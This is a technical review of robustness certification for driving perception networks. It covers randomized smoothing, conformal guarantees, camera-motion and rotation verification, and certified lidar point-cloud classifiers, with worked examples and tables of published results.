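SegCertify usually runs the network 110 times per image. On hardware that runs the network 30 times per second, this would take 3.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 110 metres. The 2,000 passes for median smoothing would take 67 seconds. Running the passes in parallel on more processors would shorten the delay but not reduce the computation.

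Fischer and colleagues suggest using fewer votes and accepting a higher chance of error when speed matters. But even allowing a 10% chance of a false certificate somewhere in the image would only reduce the number of unanimous votes a pixel needs from 75 to 59.

The smoothed system is also less accurate when not under attack. Training HRNet on noisy images reduced its pixel accuracy on clean Cityscapes images from 97% to 91% and its mean IoU from 0.81 to 0.57. Mean IoU gives every class equal weight, so its larger drop suggests that most of the damage is to classes that cover few pixels, which in street scenes include pedestrians and cyclists.

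## What does a conformal guarantee on a full-size segmentation network prove?

A conformal guarantee applies to the original network, so a vehicle can run that network unchanged, without the noisy copies of the input and the loss of accuracy that come with smoothing. But the guarantee can fail for a small fraction of randomly drawn perturbations, and these may include the ones an attacker would choose.

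### Ranks, coverage and confidence

The verifier measures how far the network's output deviates on m randomly perturbed versions of one image and takes the ℓ-th smallest deviation as a threshold. The coverage is the probability that the output's deviation on a new image from the same distribution is within that threshold.

The coverage depends on which m images the verifier happened to draw. If they include too few of the bad ones, the threshold ends up too low. Hashemi and colleagues therefore state the guarantee at two levels:

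Pr[ Pr[new deviation ≤ threshold] > δ₁ ] > δ₂.

The inner probability is the coverage, and δ₂ is the confidence that the coverage exceeds δ₁.

In their main setting, Hashemi and colleagues use m = 8,000, ℓ = 7,999 and δ₁ = 0.999, so the threshold is the second-largest deviation. The coverage falls below 0.999 only if at most one of the 8,000 draws came from the 0.1% of possible images that deviate most. The expected number of such draws is eight, so the chance of none is about e⁻⁸ and the chance of exactly one is about 8e⁻⁸. The total is about 9e⁻⁸, or 0.003, which gives the reported confidence of 0.997.

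### One deviation for eight million numbers

Hashemi and colleagues tested BiSeNet, a segmentation network, on the driving dataset CamVid. The network computes 12 class scores for each of 720 × 960 pixels, or 8,294,400 scores in all. Testing each score separately would take billions of samples, so they reduce each full set of scores to a single deviation.

They first run the network on a separate training set of perturbed images. For each class score k, they record the average c(k) and the largest distance from that average, τ(k). The deviation of a new output y is then

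R = max over k of |y(k) − c(k)| / τ(k).

If R is at most the threshold, every class score lies within c(k) ± τ(k) × threshold. A single bound on R therefore bounds the class scores of all pixels at once.

Suppose that, for one pixel, the road score averaged 6 in the training set and deviated by up to 2, while the kerb score averaged 2 and deviated by up to 1. With a threshold of 1.2, the road score lies between 3.6 and 8.4 and the kerb score between 0.8 and 3.2, so the pixel is robust. With a threshold of 1.5, the ranges widen to 3 to 9 and 0.5 to 3.5, which overlap, so the pixel is unknown.

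This is the naive method, and it can be very loose because the class score that falls furthest outside its training range widens the range of every other one. With 1,000 training images, each class score has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its training range in a new image. On average, about 8,300 of BiSeNet's class scores would do so, and the worst of them determines R. Hashemi and colleagues also point out that a box of separate ranges poorly fits the outputs a network produces.

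### The surrogate network and the clipping block

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025), tighten the ranges with a surrogate, a small network that imitates the large one on perturbed versions of one image. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, a documentation page for the tool NNV, sets out the procedure:

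1. Sample perturbed images and find the few directions in which the class scores vary most (principal component analysis).
2. Train a small ReLU network to predict the output along these directions from the perturbation's parameters.
3. Compute a deterministic reachable set for the small network with star sets.
4. Measure the surrogate's errors on fresh images and bound them with the naive method.
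5. Widen the reachable set by that error bound.

If the surrogate's road score can only be between 5 and 7 and the error bound is 0.3, the final range is 4.7 to 7.3. The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is poor, because its larger errors widen the range. The method works better than the naive one when the errors are much smaller than the variation in the outputs. But star sets require a lot of computation when the perturbation has many parameters, and NNV then uses the naive method instead.

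In their later method, Hashemi and colleagues replace the small network with a clipping block. The block projects the large network's output onto a few directions, then moves it to the nearest point in the convex hull of the sampled outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them. Every clipped output lies in the hull, so the hull serves as the deterministic reachable set, and there is no second network to train or verify. The error is the difference between the large network's output and the clipped output, and the naive method bounds it as before.

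For example, suppose a pixel's road score is always exactly 1 above its kerb score, and the sampled (road, kerb) pairs run from (2, 1) to (4, 3). The hull is the line segment between these two points. A new output of (4.2, 3.2) moves to (4, 3), an error of 0.2 in each score. If the error bound is also 0.2, the road score exceeds the kerb score by at least 0.6 everywhere in the widened set, so every output in that set labels the pixel as road.

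However, the algorithm that labels the pixels does not use this relationship. It extracts a separate range for each class score, here 1.8 to 4.2 for road and 0.8 to 3.2 for kerb, and reports the pixel as unknown because the ranges overlap. The shape of the hull therefore no longer helps, and the remaining benefit comes from the smaller error bound. Bounding the difference between the two scores would let the algorithm label the pixel robust.

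Hashemi and colleagues checked both methods on a network with 60 hidden layers but only two outputs, using 200,000 calibration samples. Of a million new inputs, about 13 fell outside the naive set and 12 outside the clipping set. Both counts are close to the 15 that theory predicts for the threshold they used, the third-largest deviation.

### Results on CamVid and Cityscapes

| | BiSeNet | HRNetV2 |
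|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CamVid | Cityscapes |
| Input size | 720 × 960 | 1,024 × 2,048 |
| Labels per image | 691,200 | 131,072 |
| Parameters | 12.5 million | 65.9 million |
| Method | Clipping block | Naive |
| Perturbed images (m) | 8,000 | 921 |
| Coverage | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Confidence | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Average time per image | 18.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Hashemi and colleagues report a confidence of 0.997 for HRNetV2 as well, but this understates their result, since their formula gives 0.999. Of 921 draws, an average of 9.2 come from the worst 1% of images, and the chance that at most one does is 0.00098. About 800 draws would have been enough for 0.997.

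HRNetV2 outputs a 256 × 512 grid, so each verified label covers a block of 4 × 4 image pixels. The naive and surrogate methods gave about the same results for this network, so Hashemi and colleagues used the naive one, which is faster. Verification time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run and how many samples it processes, and only slightly on the size of the perturbation.

Hashemi and colleagues tested BiSeNet against changes to the whole image and against a darkening perturbation, which selects pixels brighter than 150 out of 255 in all three colours. The largest published example varies 41,472 pixels, 6% of the image, or 124,416 colour values. At full strength, the perturbation turns the selected pixels black. The stated size of 5/255 is presumably the width of the range, so the pixels would vary between black and almost black. The paper plots the average share of robust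 pixels over 200 images but does not give the numerical values.

They measured how loose the ranges were for one such image by running BiSeNet on a million more samples. On average, the observed range of class scores was 53% as wide as the computed one. About three samples in a million fell outside the computed ranges, although the guarantee allows 1,000 and using the second-largest of 8,000 deviations as the threshold should let through about 250. Much of this gap probably arises because the separate ranges together contain many outputs that the widened hull excludes.

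### Why almost every pixel passes

For HRNetV2, Hashemi and colleagues compare the share of pixels without a guarantee against the published figures for the smoothing methods SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify. The conformal figures are averages over 200 images.

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing noise σ | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.25 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 0.50 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
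| 0.41 | 0.25 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 0.50 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The conformal method leaves about 84 to 99 of HRNetV2's 131,072 labels undecided. Hashemi and colleagues note that the guarantees differ, and this difference makes the comparison misleading.

At a σ of 0.25, SegCertify runs the network on images with noise whose standard deviation is about 64 grey levels. The conformal method instead draws images uniformly from within the certified radius. A random perturbation is spread over all 6,291,456 of HRNetV2's input values, so a typical value changes by 0.017 of a grey level at a radius of 0.17, and by 0.084 at a radius of 0.82. If a camera rounded these images to whole grey levels, nearly all of them would turn back into the original, so it is unsurprising that the labels hardly ever change.

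An attacker limited to the same radius can concentrate the change in a few input values. At a radius of 0.82, the attacker can change 100 chosen colour values by 21 grey levels each. More generally, the attacker can put the whole change into the most damaging direction, while a random perturbation typically moves only 1/2,508 of the radius in any given direction (2,508 is the square root of the number of input values). A random move of even 1% of the radius in that direction would be 25 standard deviations out. If a pattern turned a pedestrian into "road" once the image had moved a tenth of the radius towards it, neither 921 nor a billion random draws would be likely to reveal it, and the conformal guarantee would still be true.

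Random sampling is more informative when the perturbation has few parameters. If only the brightness varies, 8,000 random values cover the range closely, and the guarantee can miss a failure only if it occupies a very small part of the range. A conformal guarantee for brightness on HRNetV2 might therefore be more useful than one for noise on every pixel, although a deterministic proof would still be stronger.

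### Can the guarantee be extended to attackers?

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a uniform distribution. They say that robust conformal inference, which allows the real distribution to differ from the sampling distribution, could easily extend the method to a worst-case distribution with a modest penalty. They leave this to future work. They also argue that a probabilistic assurance is useful where deterministic tools cannot run.

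The second argument is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the assurance for a proof. Someone could easily make that mistake with NNV, because Tumlin and colleagues offer sound and conformal analysis in the same tool, and both can report a pixel as robust.

Robust conformal inference would help less than the phrase "worst-case distribution" suggests. If a new distribution makes no image more than 100 times as likely as before, a failure rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 10%. But an attacker who always picks an image from the failing 0.1% makes failing images 1,000 times as likely, which raises the failure rate to 100%. Any method that assumes a limited change in the distribution therefore doesn't cover an attacker who always uses the single worst image.

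Smoothing does certify that image, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed network. VeriVITAL points out that setting the smoothing noise to zero would recover the original network but also shrink the certified radius to zero.

The conformal method also needs far more samples than smoothing to reach a small error. Smoothing needs 123 unanimous votes per pixel for an error of one in a billion. A conformal failure rate of one in a billion, at the same confidence of 0.997, would need about 8 billion perturbed images. At HRNetV2's pace of 921 images in 210 seconds, this would take 58 years for one original image. Each new image would also need its own calibration, since it has its own set of perturbations.

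### Conformal prediction over a dataset

Most conformal work on detectors uses ordinary labelled images instead of perturbed versions of one image, and its guarantee limits how often the detector is wrong on new images from the same source.

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) adjust three settings of a trained detector. They first set the confidence threshold so that the detector keeps enough boxes. They then choose a margin to add around each box and, separately, a rule for listing several possible classes when the detector is unsure. They make these adjustments after non-maximum suppression, so the guarantee covers the detector's final output.

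Each setting comes from a version of the rank argument. Suppose every calibration image has a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a widened box fails to contain its object and 0 otherwise. With n images and a permitted average loss of α, the method picks the smallest margin for which

(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the next image. With 999 images and an α of 0.1, at most 99 of them may fail.

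The margin depends on the confidence threshold, and both are calibrated on the same images, so the ordinary conformal argument does not apply directly. Andéol and colleagues therefore calculate two thresholds. They calibrate the margin with the stricter one, which keeps slightly fewer boxes, and use the more lenient one on new images. This preserves the guarantee without a second calibration set. The permitted errors add up, so limits of 5% for position and 5% for class give a joint limit of 10%.

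How useful the guarantee is depends on the choice of loss. One of the losses for the confidence step only requires the detector to keep at least as many boxes as the image has objects. It ignores where the boxes are, so a false box can make up for a missed pedestrian. The position step then pairs the pedestrian with the nearest remaining box, which may be far away. If this happens often in the calibration images, the margin has to grow for every box in every image.

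Unlike the robustness guarantees, the conformal guarantee is based on comparing the detector's output with the correct boxes, so a detector that is stable but wrong does not satisfy it. It assumes that the calibration and test images are independent draws from the same distribution, which successive frames of a drive are not. It also limits only the average failure rate across images. If 5% of a fleet's images show night scenes and the detector fails on half of those but on only 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 3.45%, which satisfies a limit of 5%. Andéol and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual test image is impossible without further assumptions.

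*Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, 2024) uses the same kind of risk control to produce label maps in which a pixel can have several classes. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* applies conformal calibration to the class probabilities of different segmentation networks, treating each as a black box. Neither guarantee limits how a network responds to small changes in a particular image. A network could meet its error limit over a whole dataset and still fail to segment a pedestrian when every pixel changes by one grey level.

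## How large is a certified perturbation on a high-resolution driving image?

Nobody would notice if every value in a 2,048 × 1,024 colour image changed by one grey level, but the ℓ2 norm of that change is 39 times a certified radius of 0.25. The norm is this large because it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all 6,291,456 values in the image.

### From radii to grey levels

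If all n values of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by the same amount a, the change has an ℓ2 norm of a√n. An ℓ2 radius r therefore allows a uniform change of 255 × r/√n grey levels. For the driving image, √n is 2,508. The table shows what a radius of 0.25 allows when an attacker changes the whole image or only a smaller area.

| Area | Values changed | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|
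| Whole image | 6,291,456 | 0.025 |
| Pedestrian, 60 × 170 pixels | 30,600 | 0.36 |
| Distant traffic light, 10 × 20 pixels | 600 | 2.6 |
| One colour channel of one pixel | 1 | 64 |

An ℓ∞ bound of 1/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 9.8 on the driving image but only 0.22 on a 32 × 32 colour image. An ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 0.25 therefore covers every perturbation that changes each value by at most one level on the small image, but not on images larger than 36 × 36 pixels. Conversely, an ℓ∞ proof at 1/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 1/255 at any resolution, because an ℓ2 perturbation can concentrate the whole change in one value.

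A radius also can't be interpreted without knowing its scale. Many networks first subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.225, a radius of 0.25 measured after this step is 0.056 on the original 0–1 pixel scale.

### Resizing, cropping and comparisons across resolutions

Vehicle software often shrinks the camera image before passing it to the network. If it averages each 2 × 2 block, moving an averaged pixel by a requires a camera-image change with an ℓ2 norm of at least 2a, which is reached by changing all four pixels by a. A certificate with a radius of 0.25 on the half-size image therefore gives a radius of 0.5 on the camera image. Spread evenly, either radius allows a change of 0.05 of a grey level per value. An ℓ∞ bound carries over unchanged, because averaging never increases the largest change.

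The gain depends on averaging. If the software instead keeps one pixel from each block, an attacker needs to change only the kept pixels, and the ℓ2 radius stays at 0.25.

ℓ∞ radii are therefore comparable across resolutions as tolerances per value, although the proofs may not be equally hard. ℓ2 radii are comparable only after dividing by √n, and only for changes that spread over the image. For a change to a fixed number of pixels, the undivided radius is the right one to compare. A street-scene network with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 is not as tolerant of image-wide changes as a 32 × 32 classifier with the same radius. It would need a radius of 11.3 to allow the same change per value.

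A fixed crop strengthens the claim, since nothing outside the crop can affect the network. A crop that follows a detected object needs a separate proof that the crop itself stays acceptable. Many cameras also apply a tone curve that brightens dark areas. If the curve raises brightness to the power 1/2.2, a small change at 1% of full brightness becomes 5.6 times as large. In night scenes, the tolerance proven at the network's input therefore corresponds to a much smaller tolerance at the sensor.

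### Noise, exposure, raindrops and patches

Ordinary changes in a camera image are much larger than these radii. The sizes in the next table are calculated for the driving image under the stated assumptions, not measured with a particular camera.

| Change | Grey levels per affected value | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to whole grey levels | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| Exposure 1% brighter, mid-grey scene | 1.3 | 13 |
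| Photon noise, mid-grey scene | 1.8 | 18 |
| Compression with an error of 1% of full range | 2.6 | 25 |
| Water drop over 1% of the image | 50 | 49 |
| Printed patch of 100 × 100 pixels | 128 | 87 |

The photon-noise row assumes that a pixel holds 10,000 electrons at full brightness. At half brightness it collects 5,000 on average, with a random variation of about 71, the square root of 5,000. The compression row corresponds to 40 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, the usual measure of image quality.

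Even rounding pixel values to whole grey levels changes an image by more than 0.82, the largest radius in the smoothing results for street scenes. Rounding can also change a single value by half a grey level, while the deterministic noise proofs for the runway detector cover changes of at most a fifth of a grey level.

A change outside the certified radius does not necessarily fool the network. If a smoothed network adds noise with a standard deviation of 63.75 grey levels, photon noise raises the total to only 63.78, so the network's votes would probably be almost the same. The certificate doesn't cover photon noise because the most damaging change, not random noise, determines its radius. Dirt and drops on the lens are a greater concern because they alter whole regions and can hide an object completely.

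For patches, certificates that limit the area of a change are more useful than ones that limit its norm. ObjectSeeker, a masking method, provides area-based certificates for detectors. For image classifiers, *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports certified models that run only two to five times slower than an ordinary ResNet.

### Why fewer parameters make proofs easier

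A brightness change varies only one number, so its perturbation set is a line of images instead of a box with millions of dimensions. This matters from the first layer, where a neuron with weights w₁, w₂, … computes a weighted sum of pixel values. Independent noise of size ε can move that sum by up to ε times the sum of |wᵢ|, because each pixel can move in whichever direction changes the sum most. A brightness change of size ε moves it by ε times the absolute value of the sum of the wᵢ, because every pixel shifts by the same amount and positive and negative weights offset each other. For a filter with 14 weights of +1 and 13 of −1, noise can move the sum by up to 27ε and brightness by only ε.

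This probably explains much of the difference in the runway results. Cohen and colleagues proved that every runway box was stable under brightness changes of up to 0.002, but under noise of only up to 0.0002.

Changing the contrast also produces a line of images. Blur does too if the verifier blends the sharp image x₀ with a blurred copy B(x₀), as in (1 − t)x₀ + tB(x₀). If the width of the blur varies instead, each pixel follows a curve, which the verifier has to enclose between simpler bounds.

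*GSmooth* (2022) compares several ways to handle such changes. Some deterministic methods bound each pixel's curve above and below with linear functions. VeriVis tries every possible outcome when the parameter has finitely many values. Semanify-NN adds a layer in front of the network to turn the problem into one with a norm-bounded input. *GSmooth* uses randomized smoothing and performs about as well as earlier smoothing methods on Gaussian blur and translation.

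### How a camera rotation becomes a set of images

A small camera rotation moves every edge in the image, even though a person would barely notice the change. For a camera with a 50-degree field of view across 2,048 pixels, a 0.1-degree turn shifts the centre of the image by 3.8 pixels. A pixel near the border between a dark lorry and a bright sky may change by 200 grey levels. An ℓ∞ box large enough to contain the shifted image would also contain images in which the lorry has disappeared.

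*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) avoids such a box by bounding each pixel's value as a function of the camera's movement. The method starts from a homography, a formula that maps one view of a flat surface to another. For each pixel in the new view, the homography gives the corresponding position in the original image, and interpolation gives the colour there. As the camera turns, the pixel's value traces a curve.

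The method samples this curve and fits straight lines above and below it. The curve may cross the lines between samples, so the lines are not yet sound. The curve's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast it can change, bounds how far it can cross. Suppose the curve lies 0.01 above the upper line at one sample and 0.02 above it at the next, 0.1 degrees away, and this gap can change by at most 2 per degree. Between the samples, the gap cannot exceed (0.01 + 0.02)/2 + 2 × 0.1/2 = 0.115. Moving the line up by 0.115 would make it sound between these samples. If the resulting bound is too loose, the method splits the interval and samples again.

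The formula assumes a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a road surface, with nothing in front of it. If the camera only rotates about its own centre, the formula works for any scene, because rotation, unlike sideways movement, doesn't reveal anything behind an object.

Durand and colleagues passed the bounds to the verifier VENUS and tested 100 images from each of three datasets. When the camera turned left or right (yaw) by up to 5 degrees, they proved that the label stayed the same for 25% of handwritten digits and 7% of small photographs of objects. They could prove this for none of the traffic signs, whether the camera turned by up to 5 degrees about any axis or moved by up to a metre in any direction. For a separate classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, the label stayed the same in 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres and in 1% when it turned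 by up to 1 degree.

The zero for traffic signs is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. VENUS ran out of time on 178 traffic-sign queries, and the bounds include images that no camera position could produce, so a failed proof does not show that a real camera movement would fool the network. Durand and colleagues also note that these networks were already known to be brittle under simpler ℓp-norm attacks.

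Smaller intervals are much easier to verify. The share of digits with a proof fell from 76% for yaw up to 1 degree to zero for yaw up to 10 degrees. Splitting a large interval into small ones and proving each might recover some of the missing proofs. Even the 10-centimetre interval is short for a vehicle, since a car moving at 30 metres per second travels a metre between frames at 30 frames per second.

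### Smoothing over camera positions

*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the camera's position instead of the image's pixels. The method generates images from random positions around the original one, classifies each image, and takes the most common prediction. The mathematics is the same as in ordinary smoothing, but the certified radius is measured in metres or degrees and does not depend on the number of pixels.

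The method was tested on MetaRoom, a simulated dataset of 20 indoor objects, each on a small table in an empty room. With 1,000 camera positions per image and 99% confidence, it certified 81.7% of test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the object. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, a smoothed ResNet-50 reached 96.7%.

The vote requires images from positions other than the camera's own. Hu and colleagues compute them from a dense three-dimensional point cloud of the whole room, but a car on an unfamiliar road would not have such a point cloud of its surroundings. In an experiment with a real robot arm, they used only ten samples per vote and did not compute certificates.

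*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the earlier method's random camera positions with a fixed series of closely spaced ones. It adds ordinary pixel noise to the image from each position and uses the resulting ℓ2 certificates to cover the gaps between positions. If the positions are close enough, every pixel of an in-between image matches the same pixel in at least one of the two neighbouring images. The in-between image's squared distances to its neighbours then add up to D², where D is the ℓ2 distance between the neighbours, so the nearer one is at most D/√2 away. The label therefore holds throughout the gap if both neighbours have it with a certified radius larger than D/√2.

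At a radius of 0.82, D has to stay below 1.16, but a single pixel switching from black to white changes the image by 1.73. This helps explain why the method certified almost nothing for some movements when the noise was weak. Certifying a larger image would probably take many more camera positions, because more edge pixels can switch at once.

For camera movements of up to 10 millimetres, Hu and colleagues' method certified 39.2% of test images using 3,500 projected images, while the 2022 method certified 49.1% using 10,000. The abstract's "approximately 80% certified accuracy" with 30% of the images is the first percentage divided by the second, not the share of all test images certified. In its own paper, the 2022 method certified 81.7% at ten times the distance. It probably scored lower here because the comparison used classifiers trained for pixel noise, not for camera movement. Hu and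 colleagues list the lack of tests on real driving scenes as a limitation.

### The MetaRoom benchmark

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that probabilistic certificates are not enough for safety-critical uses because some may be false. It presents what it calls the first deterministic method for verifying robustness to camera motion. A simplified version of this problem became a VNN-COMP benchmark, which, according to Ladner and colleagues, uses networks with four or six convolutional layers and images of 32 × 56 pixels. Its perturbations include camera shifts of 10⁻⁵ metres and rotations of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees.

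A hundredth of a millimetre is about a tenth of the width of a human hair. If the image spans 50 degrees, the rotation shifts its centre by less than a thousandth of a pixel. The colours can still change, because the benchmark gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point inside it, and a few points cross into a neighbouring pixel.

The 2022 smoothing results cover movements and rotations 10,000 times as large, on much deeper networks, but the guarantees hold only with 99% confidence and only for a smoothed classifier. Part of the difference probably comes from how the benchmark represents its images. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and the verifier must cover every combination of values within those ranges. This turns one camera parameter into as many as 5,376 independent pixel values, which removes the advantage of having few parameters.

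### Fog and rain

A verifier could handle fog in a similar way to camera motion. In a standard model, the contrast of an object at distance d falls to e^(−βd) times its original value, where β is the density of the fog. At β = 0.02 per metre, an object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast. If the distance at every pixel is known, each pixel value follows a smooth curve as β varies over an interval, and the verifier could enclose that curve between straight lines.

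Rain is harder because each drop has its own position, size and shape. A hundred drops with three parameters each have 300 in total, too many to split into small intervals. A second network can generate the altered images instead. A VNN-COMP benchmark on real-world distribution shifts, described by Ladner and colleagues, joins such a generator to a digit classifier and requires a proof over a range of the generator's settings. The benchmark's altered images are only slanted digits. A similar proof for rain would cover only the kinds of rain that the generator can produce.

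### Do small-norm certificates matter on the road?

Durand and colleagues argue that ℓp balls describe physical changes such as camera movement too loosely to prove anything useful. Their results also suggest that robustness to pixel noise does not carry over to camera movement. The digit and object classifiers were less robust to pitch, yaw and two of the three directions of movement than to the ℓp perturbations in earlier reports, even though some had adversarial training.

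Cohen and colleagues treat robustness to small perturbations as a "minimal requirement", since a detector that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to meet a stricter one. Small certificates can also be combined to support larger claims. Pixel-wise smoothing, for example, uses ℓ2 radii below the size of rounding errors to join thousands of camera positions into one certified movement. An ℓ∞ proof at half a grey level would also show that rounding the image cannot change the result.

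The critics are right that a small-norm certificate alone gives no assurance about rain, glare or a dirty lens, and a larger radius in the same norm would not be the most efficient way to get it. Proofs about brightness, contrast and camera motion are closer to what a safety engineer needs, because their limits are physical quantities that the engineer can compare with the vehicle's specified operating conditions.

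## What has been certified for lidar and camera-lidar fusion networks?

Rotation is easier to describe for a lidar scan than for a camera image. As a camera turns, a pixel at the edge of a dark lorry can jump from dark to bright. The coordinates of points on a rotating scanned object instead follow sines and cosines, which a verifier can enclose tightly between straight lines. Researchers have used these bounds to prove that small networks still recognise single objects after rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction. Full-size lidar and fusion detectors have so far been certified with randomized smoothing, whose certificates hold only with a preset confidence.

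### Point clouds and max pooling

*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) describes the points of a lidar scan as unordered, sparse and not on a regular grid. A perturbation can move points, as range errors do, and the usual norms measure only this movement. A perturbation can also remove points, for example when a surface absorbs the laser pulse, or add them, as when an attacker sends false signals to the sensor.

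PointNet, an early and widely used network for point clouds, runs the same small network on every point separately. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) verifies a version that computes 1,024 features per point. Global max pooling then keeps the highest value of each feature over all points. These maxima do not depend on the order of the points, which is arbitrary in a point cloud, and three more layers turn them into a class.

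Max pooling loosens the bounds because the verifier often can't determine which point has the highest value. Suppose a feature has a value x₁ between −1 and 0.25 at one point and x₂ between 0 and 1 at another. DeepPoly bounds the maximum y by x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1. The upper limit passed to later layers is a constant, so it doesn't reflect how the maximum changes with the rotation angle. If x₂ is 0, y cannot exceed 0.25, but the upper limit is still 1.

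Lorenz and colleagues' verifier, 3DCertify, uses the tighter limit y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which gives 0.25 when x₂ is 0. It finds such limits by computing the convex hull of all the cases. The computation time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify pools the points in groups of up to about ten and then pools the results.

The table shows the share of correctly classified objects proven to keep their class under rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis, when the verifier checks the whole range at once.

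| Points per object | DeepPoly pooling | 3DCertify pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

The tighter limit helps, but the share still falls steeply as the number of points grows.

### From a rotation to linear bounds

3DCertify encloses each coordinate between two parallel lines. It takes the tangent to the coordinate's curve at the middle of the angle range, then uses the second derivative to bound how far the curve can be from the tangent.

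A point at (1, 0), one unit from the axis, moves to (cos θ, sin θ) after a rotation by θ radians. The tangents at θ = 0 are x = 1 and y = θ, and the error in x is −½ cos ξ · θ² for some angle ξ between 0 and θ. For rotations of up to 1 degree, interval arithmetic bounds this error between −0.00015 and 0, which is at most about 0.4 millimetres on a car-sized object. For rotations of up to 60 degrees, the lower bound is −0.55, more than half the object's radius. Because the error grows with the square of the angle, splitting a large rotation into small pieces greatly reduces it.

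The same calculation covers any transformation with continuous second derivatives, such as twisting, which rotates each point by an angle proportional to its height, and tapering, which widens or narrows the object with height. It also covers shearing, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height. Shearing is linear, so its bounds are exact. The chain rule extends the method to combinations of these transformations.

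Lorenz and colleagues also adapted DeepG, an earlier method for images that finds nearly optimal lines by sampling and optimization. It certified almost the same share of objects as the tangents but took far longer. For a combined twist, taper and rotation, computing the lines took 65 seconds with DeepG and 0.065 seconds with the tangents.

### What 3DCertify proved

The classification tests used 100 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed shapes in 40 categories such as tables and aeroplanes. The segmentation tests used ShapeNet-Part, where the network labels each point with the part it belongs to, such as the leg of a chair. For the rotation rows, the range of angles was divided into pieces of 2 degrees per axis for classification and 5 degrees for segmentation.

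| Task | Transformation | Points | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Vertical axis, ±60° | 64 | 95.7% of objects |
| Classification | Two axes, ±10° | 64 | 73.9% of objects |
| Classification | Three axes, ±5° | 64 | 58.7% of objects |
| Classification | Shear, ±0.03 | 64 | 70.7% of objects |
| Classification | Taper, ±0.2 | 64 | 28.3% of objects |
| Part segmentation | Vertical axis, ±10° | 64 | 95.6% of points |
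| Part segmentation | Vertical axis, ±5° | 1,024 | 95.5% of points |

The percentages count only objects or points that the network labelled correctly to begin with.

The result for one axis is much stronger than for three because each added axis multiplies the number of pieces the range must be split into. A range of ±60 degrees needs 60 pieces for one axis but would need 216,000 for all three.

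Robustness is much harder to verify when every point can move independently. When each coordinate could change by 0.01 on an object scaled to a radius of 1, 3DCertify proved robustness for none of the objects with ordinarily trained networks. Certified training raised the share of objects proven robust to 91.4% for 64 points, but lowered the network's accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6%. For a car, 0.01 is about 2.5 centimetres, which is similar in size to lidar range errors. These proofs are therefore more relevant to a real sensor than the image proofs for noise of a fraction of a grey level.

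Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the tangent method is fast enough for real-time use and report computing bounds for 300,000 points in about 0.1 seconds, but this time covers only the bounds on the input. Passing the bounds through PointNet took 56 to 119 seconds for an object of 64 points, depending on the size of the pooling groups. At 76 seconds per piece, the 60 pieces that cover ±60 degrees would take 76 minutes per object.

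The tests are also much simpler than a road scene. Each point cloud contains one complete object, centred and scaled. A road scan has on the order of 100,000 points, shows each vehicle only from the sensor's side, and does not separate one object from the next. Rotating a real car would hide some surfaces from the sensor and reveal others, but 3DCertify rotates a fixed set of points.

### Faster bounds and a doubtful pooling rule

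3DCertify can't handle PointNet's alignment networks, which predict a matrix from the point cloud and multiply the points or features by it. Both factors depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. 3DVerifier, by Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), encloses the product between two planes. If p lies between 1 and 2 and q between 3 and 5, the planes are

3p + q − 3 ≤ pq ≤ 5p + q − 5.

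At p = 1.5 and q = 4, they give limits of 5.5 and 6.5 around the true product of 6.

3DVerifier searches for the largest distance every point can move without changing the class. The table gives the time for one step of that search on networks without alignment, and Mu and colleagues ran up to ten steps per object.

| Layers and pooling | Points | 3DCertify | 3DVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, max | 64 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
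| 9, max | 64 | 51 s | 8.3 s |
| 9, average | 64 | 92 s | 8.9 s |
| 9, max | 512 | 487 s | 58 s |
| 5, average | 1,024 | 472 s | 50 s |

The last two rows cover only ten objects because 3DCertify stopped before finishing the full set of 100. The largest speed-up in Mu and colleagues' results is about tenfold, although they describe the gain as "orders-of-magnitude". One step took about 128 seconds for a nine-layer PointNet with an alignment network and 1,024 points.

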